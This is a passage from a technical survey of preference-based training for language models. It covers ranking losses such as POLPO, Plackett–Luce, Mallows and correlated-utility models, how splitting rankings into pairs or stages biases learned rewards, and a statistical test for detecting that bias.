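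Mult-DPO did well at recommendation, which depends mainly on the order of the items. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on books, films and Reddit conversations about what to watch, and measured discounted cumulative gain over the top five recommendations, scaled from 0 to 1. The best of the other DPO-style methods summed the losses over all pairs of a liked and an ignored item. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Mult-DPO scored 0.137 on Reddit, where users' lists of liked items were longest, and the pairwise method scored 0.115. On books, the scores were 0.129 and 0.125, a difference not much larger than the standard error of 0.002 to 0.0035.

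A version for several rating levels applies the surrogate to each level against everything below it. With four levels on the film data, it raised the smaller model's score from 0.065 to 0.073, so finer judgments helped when users had made them. Zhu and colleagues didn't test recommendations from the exact loss. To compute it, they restricted the training data to cases with at most three liked items, and they considered the remaining data too small for a useful test.

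### POLPO and several verifiers

Code usually has to pass several tests, and the results can form a partial order without layers. Suppose that program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 3, and C passes only test 1. A passes every test that C passes and one more, so A is better however the tests are weighted. This relation is called Pareto dominance. B passes a test that A and C fail, but fails one that they both pass, so the tests don't place it above or below either of them.

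*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) trains on these comparisons. Its method, POLPO, uses DPO's implicit rewards as scores and maximises the total probability of the full rankings compatible with all the dominance relations. Here A must precede C and B can go anywhere, so the compatible rankings are ABC, ACB and BAC. In the running example, their probabilities add up to 84/105, or 4/5. B's score cancels out of the sum, so this is the Bradley–Terry probability of A over C.

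POLPO avoids listing the rankings by working through sets of remaining responses. Let H(R) be the probability that the judge orders the set R without breaking any of the required comparisons. Then

$$H(R) = \sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in R} w_j}\, H(R \setminus \{i\})$$

where i runs over the responses in R that no other response in R has to precede, and the empty set has H = 1. With A, B and C all remaining, either A or B may come next. If A does, nothing can go wrong afterwards. If B does, A must still beat C, which has probability 4/5. The result is 4/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 4/5 = 4/5.

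The fraction's denominator includes responses that aren't allowed to come next. Without them, every step would succeed with probability 1, and there would be no training signal.

Many rankings share the same remaining set, so the program stores each value of H once. The number of subsets grows from 256 for eight responses to 65,536 for 16. Yamashita and colleagues first split the responses into groups wherever every response in one group dominates every response in the next. They skip a prompt if a group that still needs this calculation has more than 16 responses. In their coding experiments, computing the loss added less than 0.1% to training time compared with GRPO.

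The first experiment trains a small program generator on FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program replaces multiples of two numbers with words. Each generated program is tested on 60 inputs. In all five runs on each of three versions of the task, the generator trained with POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 sampled programs. With GRPO, it never reached that level within 512,000 samples when only passing every test was rewarded, because it had to find a correct program before it could learn anything. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, GRPO succeeded in seven of 15 runs.

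In one of those versions, the two numbers were 3 and 11, so 33 was the only input up to 60 that needed both words. After 153,600 programs, GRPO trained on the fraction of tests passed satisfied 98% of the tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly, compared with 99.28% for POLPO. A program that gets 33 right but several other inputs wrong scores lower on the fraction passed than one that fails only on 33, whereas POLPO leaves the two unordered.

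The larger experiments compare the exact sum with GraphDPO and with ordinary DPO on every dominance pair. All three use the same comparisons, so the experiments directly test different ways of splitting a partial order. The figures are the percentage of prompts on which the model met every requirement. On MathIF, the answer also had to be mathematically correct.

| Task and model | POLPO | GraphDPO | DPO on all pairs |
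|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP coding, Qwen3-0.6B | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| MBPP coding, Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| APPS coding, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 25.9 | 21.8 | 21.7 |
| IFM5 instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.3 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| MulDimIF instructions, Qwen3-4B | 90.1 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| MathIF, Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning | 33.8 | 24.8 | 31.9 |

POLPO leads in every row. On MBPP with the smaller model, its 5-point lead over separate pairs is well outside the variation among three training runs, but on IFM5 its lead of 0.3 is within that variation. The APPS figures come from one run per method.

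The results depended on the choice of comparisons as well as the loss. When Yamashita and colleagues kept the exact sum but ranked programs by the fraction of tests passed, the smaller model's score on MBPP fell from 44.7% to 42.0%. The larger model's score differed by only half a percentage point.

GraphDPO looks weaker in these tests than in those of Liu and colleagues. On APPS, it beat GRPO by about 4 points in their tests but trailed it by about 2 points in these. The two teams used different models and different selections of APPS problems. Each team's method also came first in its own tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either.

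POLPO gets no training signal from a prompt when no response dominates another, which becomes more likely with more tests. If two programs each pass every test with probability 1/2, independently, one dominates the other 59% of the time with three tests and 11% of the time with ten. Real tests tend to pass or fail together, which helps, and sampling more responses gives more pairs that might be comparable. But a developer with dozens of unrelated requirements may have to group them or accept some ranking by total score.

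### When positions decide what the data contain

Comparisons can also go missing after the judge has ranked the responses, for instance when a company keeps only the top two from each ranking. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, call this rank-dependent coarsening. The judge produces a full ranking, and a second process then reveals only the responses in certain positions, regardless of which responses they are.

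Best versus worst and the adjacent split are deliberate versions of the same process. With inherited data, nobody may know that this process took place, because a file of pairs looks the same whether each pair came from a fresh comparison or from the top of a longer list.

In an example from Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues, three items have worths of 14, 5 and 1, and the data contain only the items in the top two places.

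| Comparison | True probability | Share of wins in the data |
|---|---|---|
| First item over second | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| First item over third | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Second item over third | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The weak item gains the most, because it appears in the data only when it ranks in the top two, and its many last places go unrecorded. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this data would make it look far better than it is.

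If the process picks every pair of positions equally often, the bias disappears, as it does under the all-pairs split. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues also note that a biased fit can still return the right order, but this depends on the process hiding items without regard to which items they are. They describe a process that reveals one particular item only when it comes last, which would make that item look bad even if it were the best.

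The simplest remedy is to record which other responses were available. If the data show that the first item ranked first and the second ranked second out of three, the two stages have probabilities 14/20 and 5/6, and the ordinary stagewise loss applies. Dropping the third response from the file turns this valid pair of choices into a biased comparison.

### Noisier places in the ranking

Even a complete ranking may be less reliable in some positions than in others. A labeler may choose the best answer carefully and then rush through ordering the rest. Chapman and Staelin (1982) and Hausman and Ruud (1987) found more noise in the lower ranks in surveys that asked people to rank options. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the judge applies the same worths at every stage, and its loss relies heavily on the last positions.

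In an extreme case, a judge picks the best of A, B and C with probabilities proportional to their worths of 4, 2 and 1, then tosses a coin to decide which of the other two comes second. Fitting the stagewise loss to a very large number of these rankings gives worths of 2.20, 1.23 and 1, and the all-pairs loss gives 2.46, 1.35 and 1. Fitting only the first stage gives 4, 2 and 1, because the coin tosses don't affect it.

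Dropping the later stages is therefore safe, but it loses the precision that a careful judge's later choices would add. Giving them a smaller weight is a compromise that reduces the distortion in this example but can't remove it, because any weight on a random choice still moves the scores closer together.

A more precise remedy is to let the judge's sharpness vary by stage. The probability of choosing y_k at stage k becomes

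$$\frac{e^{\lambda_k r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\lambda_k r(x,y_j)}}$$

with λ₁ fixed at 1. A value of λ₂ = 0.5 means that the second choice reflects only half of each score gap, and λ₂ = 0 means that it is a coin toss. Fitting these numbers along with the scores lets reliable stages keep their full influence. It takes only K−2 more parameters for the whole dataset, since the last stage involves no choice.

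The same formula gives a simple test of reliability. A team can train a reward model on first choices, hold its scores fixed, and estimate λ for each later stage on new rankings. If all the values are close to 1, there is no reason to discard anything. Testing is better than assuming that the bottom of the list is always the least reliable part, because a labeler may spot a nonsensical answer at once and hesitate over the middle. Values below 1 can also mean that the judge eliminates the worst response first instead of choosing the best.

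### Wrong labels and uneven signals

Some errors don't depend on a response's position in the ranking. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* addresses rankings whose labels may be wrong. Distributionally robust methods in general minimise the worst average loss over all datasets within some distance of the observed data, rather than the average loss on the observed data itself.

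For example, suppose A beats B in two thirds of the comparisons and the developer allows for up to one in ten of all the results being wrong in the same direction. In the worst case, A's true rate is 0.567, so the fitted odds fall from 2:1 to 1.31:1. If A won every comparison, the odds would stop at 9:1 instead of growing without limit. If A won 55% of the time, the two scores would be equal, because the errors could have reversed the majority.

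The protection shrinks every gap, which is a drawback when the labels are right. It is most useful where a wrong label would otherwise lead to an extreme score, as when each prompt has one ranking and a large network can memorise it. It doesn't distinguish wrong labels from right ones, and a developer who sets the allowance too high will discard real but narrow preferences.

ResponseRank, a 2025 method, uses a signal of preference strength to form rankings only within groups where the signal is comparable. Suppose the signal is the time a labeler takes to decide, with quick decisions suggesting clear preferences. One labeler takes 5 seconds over an easy comparison and 10 over a hard one, while a slower labeler takes 20 and 40. A single ranking of all four times would treat the slower labeler's easy decision as less clear than the faster labeler's hard one. Ranking each labeler's decisions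 separately still puts the easy decision ahead of the hard one, but leaves decisions by different labelers unordered relative to each other.

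## When a comparison depends on the other responses

Under the Plackett–Luce model, the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are in the set. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Training on first choices, all pairs or the stagewise split then leads to the same scores, given enough rankings. If the property fails, the three splits lead to different scores even with unlimited rankings, so the choice of split affects what the model learns.

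### A response and its near copy

Suppose a prompt has two equally good kinds of answer. Response A is one kind, B is the other, and B′ is B with a few words changed. Half the annotators prefer A, and the other half prefer B and B′. All of them rank B and B′ next to each other, in random order, so the rankings ABB′, AB′B, BB′A and B′BA occur equally often. Let B and B′ each have worth 1, and let A have worth a.

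This is the same pattern as in the earlier example, where half the judges rank a response first and half rank it last. Using only first choices gives a = 2, because a/(a+2) must equal 1/2. Using all pairs gives a = 1, because A is above each copy of B in half the rankings.

The stagewise likelihood uses both choices in each ranking. When A comes first, the ranking has probability a/(a+2) × 1/2. When a copy of B comes first, the other copy then beats A, and the probability is 1/(a+2) × 1/(a+1). The average log-likelihood, leaving out constants, is

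$$\tfrac12 \log a - \log(a+2) - \tfrac12 \log(a+1)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives 2a² + a − 2 = 0, so a = (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.78. The value is below 1 because A takes part in the second stage only when a copy of B has already won, and it loses there every time.

With three copies of B instead of two, the worth of A rises to 3 with first choices, stays at 1 with all pairs and drops to 0.65 with the stagewise likelihood. DPO magnifies these differences. With two copies and β = 0.1, training on first choices multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, while training on the stagewise split divides them by about 12, even though equal numbers of annotators preferred A and B.

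Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example Gerard Debreu published in 1960. It matters more for sampled responses than in the bus example, because all K responses come from the same model and the same prompt. If the model has only two ways of answering, any three samples include two of the same kind. If one kind has probability 0.8, then among sets of four samples that contain both kinds, about seven in ten have three of the common kind and one of the rare kind.

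A simple remedy is to remove near copies, either before anyone ranks the responses or afterwards, using only the text to identify them. Without B′, the rankings above are AB and BA in equal numbers, and every split gives A a worth of 1. Deciding what counts as a copy is difficult, since two answers can have the same content but differ in tone.

### The incentive against common answers

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, analyse how near copies affect a trained model. They argue that people's choices between texts must violate the axiom, because any text has others that mean nearly the same. For example, if people are evenly divided between "dog" and "cat" as a guess at their favourite pet, adding "feline" shouldn't make anyone less likely to pick "dog". They don't measure how often such cases arise in real preference data.

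In the simulation, 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer the other, and nobody cares which message of a given kind they get. The starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, and people choose from sets of its samples. With two messages per set, both DPO and reward-model training produce a model that writes the popular kind. With larger sets, the trained model writes the unpopular kind almost every time.

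They prove that this happens, as the dataset grows, when the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}$$

where ζ is the probability that the starting model writes the popular kind and K is at least 3. F is the average share of popular messages in the sets that contain both kinds. For ζ = 0.8 and K = 4 it is 0.66. People pick the popular kind 60% of the time, which is less often than blind guessing would, so the fitted reward for it is lower. At K = 9, F is 0.77, and even a 75% majority loses. The proof assumes a reward model that gives one score to each kind.

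A kind of answer therefore earns less reward when it is common among the samples, which is a perverse incentive. The problem is worse when the starting model already writes good answers most of the time, because those answers split the reward among themselves.

Xu and colleagues then trained a real reward model, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". Each set of answers used for training contained one short answer from GPT-3.5 and either one or three fuller answers from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that favoured concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time with both set sizes. On new pairs, the reward model trained on sets of two predicted GPT-4's choice about 70% of the time. The one trained on sets of four was right less than half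 the time, because it usually gave the GPT-3.5 answer the higher score.

The reversal occurs because the short answer wins 30% of the choices, while each of the three fuller ones wins about 23%. The fitted odds therefore favour the short answer by 1.29 to 1.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such a choice into several pairs might be more robust. This doesn't help if the judge only named a winner, because the short answer then beats a given fuller answer in 30% of the sets and loses to it in 23%, which gives the same ratio of 1.29. Pairs help when the judge has ranked all four responses. An annotator who likes detail then ranks all three fuller answers above the short one, so each fuller answer beats the short one in 70% of the sets and loses to it in 30%.

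Some methods fail even with sets of two. Inclusive learning and SLiC use a response's own log-probability as its score, without a reference model, so the number of ways to phrase an idea affects the result. In one of Xu and colleagues' calculations, 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 phrasings to one with 100. Matching the pairwise preferences then gives the preferred idea's 10 phrasings a combined probability of only 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which can be reworded in more ways. DPO avoids the problem for pairs because it scores each response relative to a reference model, which already spreads its probability over the phrasings.

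### Annotators with opposite tastes

The axiom also fails when annotators disagree systematically. Suppose half of them rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. Each response in a pair then wins half the time, as it would if all the annotators were indifferent and ranked at random. Someone who sees only the pairs can't tell the two situations apart.

Choices among all three responses quickly distinguish these annotators from indifferent ones. Indifferent annotators would pick B a third of the time, but these annotators never do. If ten annotators choose and none picks B, indifference is implausible, because ten indifferent annotators would all avoid B with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

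| Split | Near copy: worth of A, with B and B′ at 1 | Opposite tastes: worth of B, with A and C at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | 2 | 0 |
| All pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Stagewise | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Each other against last | 0.5 | No finite value |

Using only first choices ranks B worst, while the stagewise split ranks it best, because B wins every second stage. With A and C fixed at 1, the stagewise likelihood is highest at b = √2. In the near-copy example, 1 is arguably the right answer, since users would on average be as happy with A as with B. Here it isn't clear that any single answer is right. B is nobody's first or last choice, and whether a model should write the compromise or fully please half its users is a question of values, which anyone choosing a loss function implicitly answers.

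Where annotators also rated the responses, Nagpal suggests using these absolute ratings to estimate how the utilities are distributed. If one annotator rates a response 5 and another rates it 1, the ratings show a disagreement that a pairwise comparison would not show.

### What pairs can't identify

In both examples, the utilities are correlated. An annotator who likes B also likes B′, and one who likes A dislikes C. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that allows this, the correlated probit. The utilities of n responses follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each utility varies and how each pair varies together. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice, so the paper fixes the overall level and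 scale.

They prove that for three or more responses, whatever the true μ and Σ are, infinitely many other values give the same probability for every pair. More pairwise data therefore can't identify the true values. One should expect this because, after fixing the level and scale, the model has n − 2 more free parameters than there are pairs.

The clearest case has equal means. Every pair is then even, whatever the correlations. The probability that A beats both B and C is

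$$P(A \text{ first}) = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

where ρ is the correlation between A's lead over B and A's lead over C. Independent utilities with equal variances give ρ = 1/2 and a probability of 1/3. If B and C are near copies, ρ approaches 1 and A comes first half the time. If A and C are opposites and B lies between them, the corresponding ρ for B approaches −1, and B never comes first.

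Best-of-three choices supply the missing information. Combined with pairs, they give the probability of every ranking of three responses, because

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \succ C) - P(B \text{ first of three})$$

If B is above C, either B is first or the ranking is ABC. So the probability of ABC is the probability that B is above C minus the probability that B is first. In the running example, where A, B and C have worths 4, 2 and 1, this gives the correct value, 2/3 − 2/7 = 8/21.

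Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine μ and Σ. Only the differences between three utilities matter, so we can draw the utilities as a point in a plane. Three lines divide the plane into six slices, one per ranking. The pair probabilities give the average point's distance from each line, in standard deviations, and the slice probabilities then give the angles between the lines. For more than three responses, the estimator solves many triples separately and combines the results using the pairs that the triples share.

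To estimate every entry of μ and Σ to within ε, the estimator needs a number of three-way rankings that grows as n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. The bound on this number also contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Since γ is at most 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, so the bound is useful only for showing how the number of rankings grows, not for estimating how many are needed. The n² growth is also a practical obstacle, because every pair of responses must appear in many triples. A sampled response usually appears in only one ranking, so a version of the estimator for language models would have to predict correlations from the text of the responses.

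Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the model by showing it a person's ranking of four items and asking it to predict the order of two others. On simulated data with equal means and strong correlations, the version trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the version trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, the same as chance. The gains were smaller on real preferences, which were for sushi, jokes and films rather than language-model responses. On one sushi dataset, the best-of-three version reached 68%, compared with 65% for the pairwise version and 66% for the ordinary logit model, which assumes the axiom. On most of the film data, the best-of-three version matched the logit model.

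### Letting the set shift the scores

The context model of Seshadri and colleagues allows each response in the set to raise or lower the score of every other. If u_xz is the effect of z's presence on x, the probability of choosing x from the set S is

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{z \in S \setminus x} u_{xz}\big)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp\big(\sum_{z \in S \setminus y} u_{yz}\big)}$$

and a ranking repeats this choice at every stage. Plackett–Luce is a special case. The full model has n(n−1) effects, or 72 for nine responses. A smaller version gives each response two lists of r numbers and calculates the effects from those.

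With r = 8, the average negative log-likelihood of unseen sushi rankings fell from 14.24 under Plackett–Luce to 13.47, which makes a typical ranking about twice as probable. On ballots from Dublin North, it fell from 8.36 to 7.59. It did not improve on one collection of smaller election datasets. In three sets of election ballots, the improvement came from better predictions of the places just below the top, and the two models predicted first place about equally well.

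The flexibility requires more data. For ℓ rankings, the squared error of the Plackett–Luce scores grows as n/ℓ. The proven bound for the full context model grows as n⁷/ℓ, although simulations suggest the error grows at a rate closer to n²/ℓ.

A context model also doesn't give each response a single score, which preference training needs. It can fit the near-copy rankings arbitrarily closely, but only by predicting that B beats A almost every time when they are the only two options, because the remaining copy of B always beats A at the second stage. A fresh comparison of A and B would be even, so the model's effects can't be read as quality, although it predicts rankings well.

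### Losses based on the Mallows model

The Mallows model gives a ranking less probability the further it lies from a reference order. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses it to let the strength of agreement vary by prompt. The dispersion φ(x) is near 0 when people agree on the answer, as with 1 + 1, and near 1 when they don't, as with the best city to live in. One version of the loss multiplies DPO's gap between implicit rewards by −2 log φ(x), which is large when people agree and close to zero when they don't. *MallowsPO* estimates φ(x) from how spread out the language model's own output is. Adding this factor to another training method raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 model by nearly 2 percentage points.

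MallowsPO still trains on pairs, so it can't distinguish opposite tastes from indifference. It would give both prompts a small weight.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, extend the idea to choices from larger sets. They use a version of the Mallows model from Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, in which the probability of choosing y from S has a simple formula:

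$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{d}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{|S|-1}}$$

where d is the number of responses in S that the reference order places above y. Each stage of the ordinary Mallows model follows the same formula, so the axiom fails here as it did there.

However, the Mallows model doesn't handle near copies correctly. If φ = 1/2 and the reference order has only two responses, A above B, then adding a copy of B at the bottom lowers A's probability of coming first from 2/3 to 4/7, even though nobody's opinion of A has changed.

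Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses that a reward model had ranked. The table gives win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts. "Top two" means the judge picks the best and second-best of five responses.

| Loss and data | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
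| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| Plackett–Luce stages, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, one pair | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

The Mallows loss on the top two does best in every column here, but dropping the axiom is probably not the reason. Most of its gain over DPO on Arena-Hard already appears with one pair, where there is no third response for the choice to depend on. When the model gets a pair badly wrong, the DPO gradient is largest but the Mallows gradient approaches zero, which limits the damage from wrong labels. With the top two, the Mallows loss leads the Plackett–Luce loss by 1.4 points on Arena-Hard, and the 95% intervals overlap widely. Its lead over DPO is under a point after length correction, so longer answers may account for much of the uncorrected lead of 13 points. With Gemma-2-9B, DPO had the higher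 length-corrected rate, 58.0% against 55.6%.

The data couldn't have shown a failure of the axiom, because a reward model with fixed scores always ranks any two responses in the same order, whatever else is in the set.

### Several orderings, or a partial one

A mixture model assumes that the axiom holds within each group of judges but not across groups. Each ranking comes from group k with probability π_k, and each group has its own worths. Two groups are enough to reproduce both the near-copy rankings and the opposite tastes to any desired accuracy.

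A team that uses one AI judge can face the same problem as a team with divided annotators, because a single model's answers can reflect more than one ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight language models to compare 50 items in each of four domains, repeating every pair many times with different wordings and in both orders. If one ordering with independent noise produced the answers, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as either of those results occurred. The answers broke this rule so often that Chawla and colleagues reject a single ordering for nearly every model and domain, and for all of them after holding the wording and order of presentation fixed. In one set of moral dilemmas about a runaway car, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose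 to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their mixture of Bradley–Terry models predicted unseen choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. The estimated number of orderings for the moral dilemmas was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for human respondents and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest figures are doubtful, since in simulations the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. Because the method learns from pairs, it also misses differences that cancel out. Two exactly opposite orderings with equal weight would make every pair even, which looks like noise.

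*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) models each judge as having a partial order in mind, not necessarily a complete one. In the simplest version, the judge returns, at random, one of the full rankings that agree with that partial order. In the earlier partial order with A above C and B comparable with neither, the possible rankings are ABC, ACB and BAC, so A ranks above B two times in three. If C is absent, A ranks above B only half the time. The comparison of A and B therefore depends on C, and even the all-pairs split gives different odds with and without it. In the near-copy example, by contrast, A is above B half the time whether or not B′ is in the list.

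Each judge has a separate partial order, but the hierarchy lets judges share information through a common one. In the full model, A ranks above B only if it scores higher on all of several hidden features, and with a single feature the model reduces to Plackett–Luce. Li and colleagues report that the full model predicts listeners' preferences between sounds and AI agents' recorded actions better than existing models. Its main drawback is computation. Counting the rankings that agree with a partial order is feasible for up to about 40 items, which is ample for sampled responses, but fitting the model takes a long random simulation. It also needs several lists from each judge.

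### Whether the scores serve anyway

The case for Plackett–Luce is that it is simple, takes very little computation and gives each response a single score, which may be useful even if the probabilities are wrong. Much of the evidence supports this. Seshadri and colleagues' context model predicted first place no better than Plackett–Luce on election ballots, and correlated utilities improved predictions on real data by at most a couple of points. In Tang and Feng's experiments, the Plackett–Luce loss came close to the Mallows loss on the same data.

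But that reply works only if the scores put the responses in the right order, and they can fail to. Xu and colleagues' reward model preferred the answer that most of its simulated annotators rejected. That experiment used one prompt and only first choices, so a defender of the reply might propose using all pairs instead. Using all pairs gives the right worths in the near-copy example, but only because the copy is exactly as good as the original.

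Suppose instead that B′ is B with a typo, so everyone ranks it just below B. Let 55% of annotators rank A over B over B′ and 45% rank B over B′ over A. The average rank of A is 1.9 and that of B is 1.55. Fitting all pairs orders responses by average rank, so B gets the higher score although most annotators prefer A. A would score higher only if more than two thirds of annotators preferred it to B. Fitting only first choices gives the right order here, since 55% of annotators put A first and 45% put B first.

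*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. With two options, the trained policy almost always produced the one that the majority preferred. After a third option joined the data, it almost always produced the other. (The paper tests a related condition from voting theory, under which the collective choice between two options must not depend on a third.)

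The scores therefore work well when the responses are distinct and the judges broadly agree. Near-duplicate responses and disagreement among judges can reverse the order under either split, and nobody has measured how often this happens in real preference datasets.

### Checking with two splits

A team can check its own rankings for this dependence by fitting them under two consistent splits, such as first choices and the stagewise likelihood. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error, that is evidence against Plackett–Luce.

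Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed a test with this logic in 1984 for people choosing one option from a list. It fits the model to all the choices, fits it again to the choices that fall within a smaller set of options, and compares the two sets of estimates. For two splits of a ranking, let d be the difference between the two estimates of the score gaps and V the variance of that difference. The statistic

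$$H = d^{\top} V^{-1} d$$

follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples if the model holds, with as many degrees of freedom as there are score gaps. When one estimate is the stagewise likelihood, V is simply the variance of the other estimate minus the variance of the stagewise one, because the stagewise likelihood is fully efficient under the model. For other combinations, the team can estimate V by resampling whole prompts.

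In the near-copy example, the score gap between A and B is 0.69 from first choices and −0.25 from the stagewise likelihood, a difference of 0.94. Under Plackett–Luce, the variance of that difference is about 2.6/n for n rankings of three equally good responses, so a dozen rankings would be enough to put the difference more than two standard errors from zero.

With one ranking per prompt, the scores have to come from a shared reward model, and training it twice takes a lot of compute. The team can instead freeze the network and refit only its last layer, once for each way of splitting the rankings. It can also take a model trained on all pairs and compare its predicted first choices with the real ones on held-out prompts. In the near-copy example, that model predicts that A comes first a third of the time, but A comes first half the time. If every prompt had this pattern, about 32 prompts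 would be enough to detect the difference.

The splits can also disagree because annotators eliminate the worst response first or rush through the lower places, so a gap alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Differences in benchmark results are poor evidence because training can produce them. Models trained with Tang and Feng's two losses on the same top-two data differ by 6 points on Arena-Hard, although a fixed reward model supplied the rankings. Real failures can also cancel out if some prompts have copies of the better answer and others have copies of the worse one. Measuring the gap separately for prompts with and without near copies deals with both problems. If the gap appears mainly on prompts with copies, and favours the response that has none, the copies are probably the cause.
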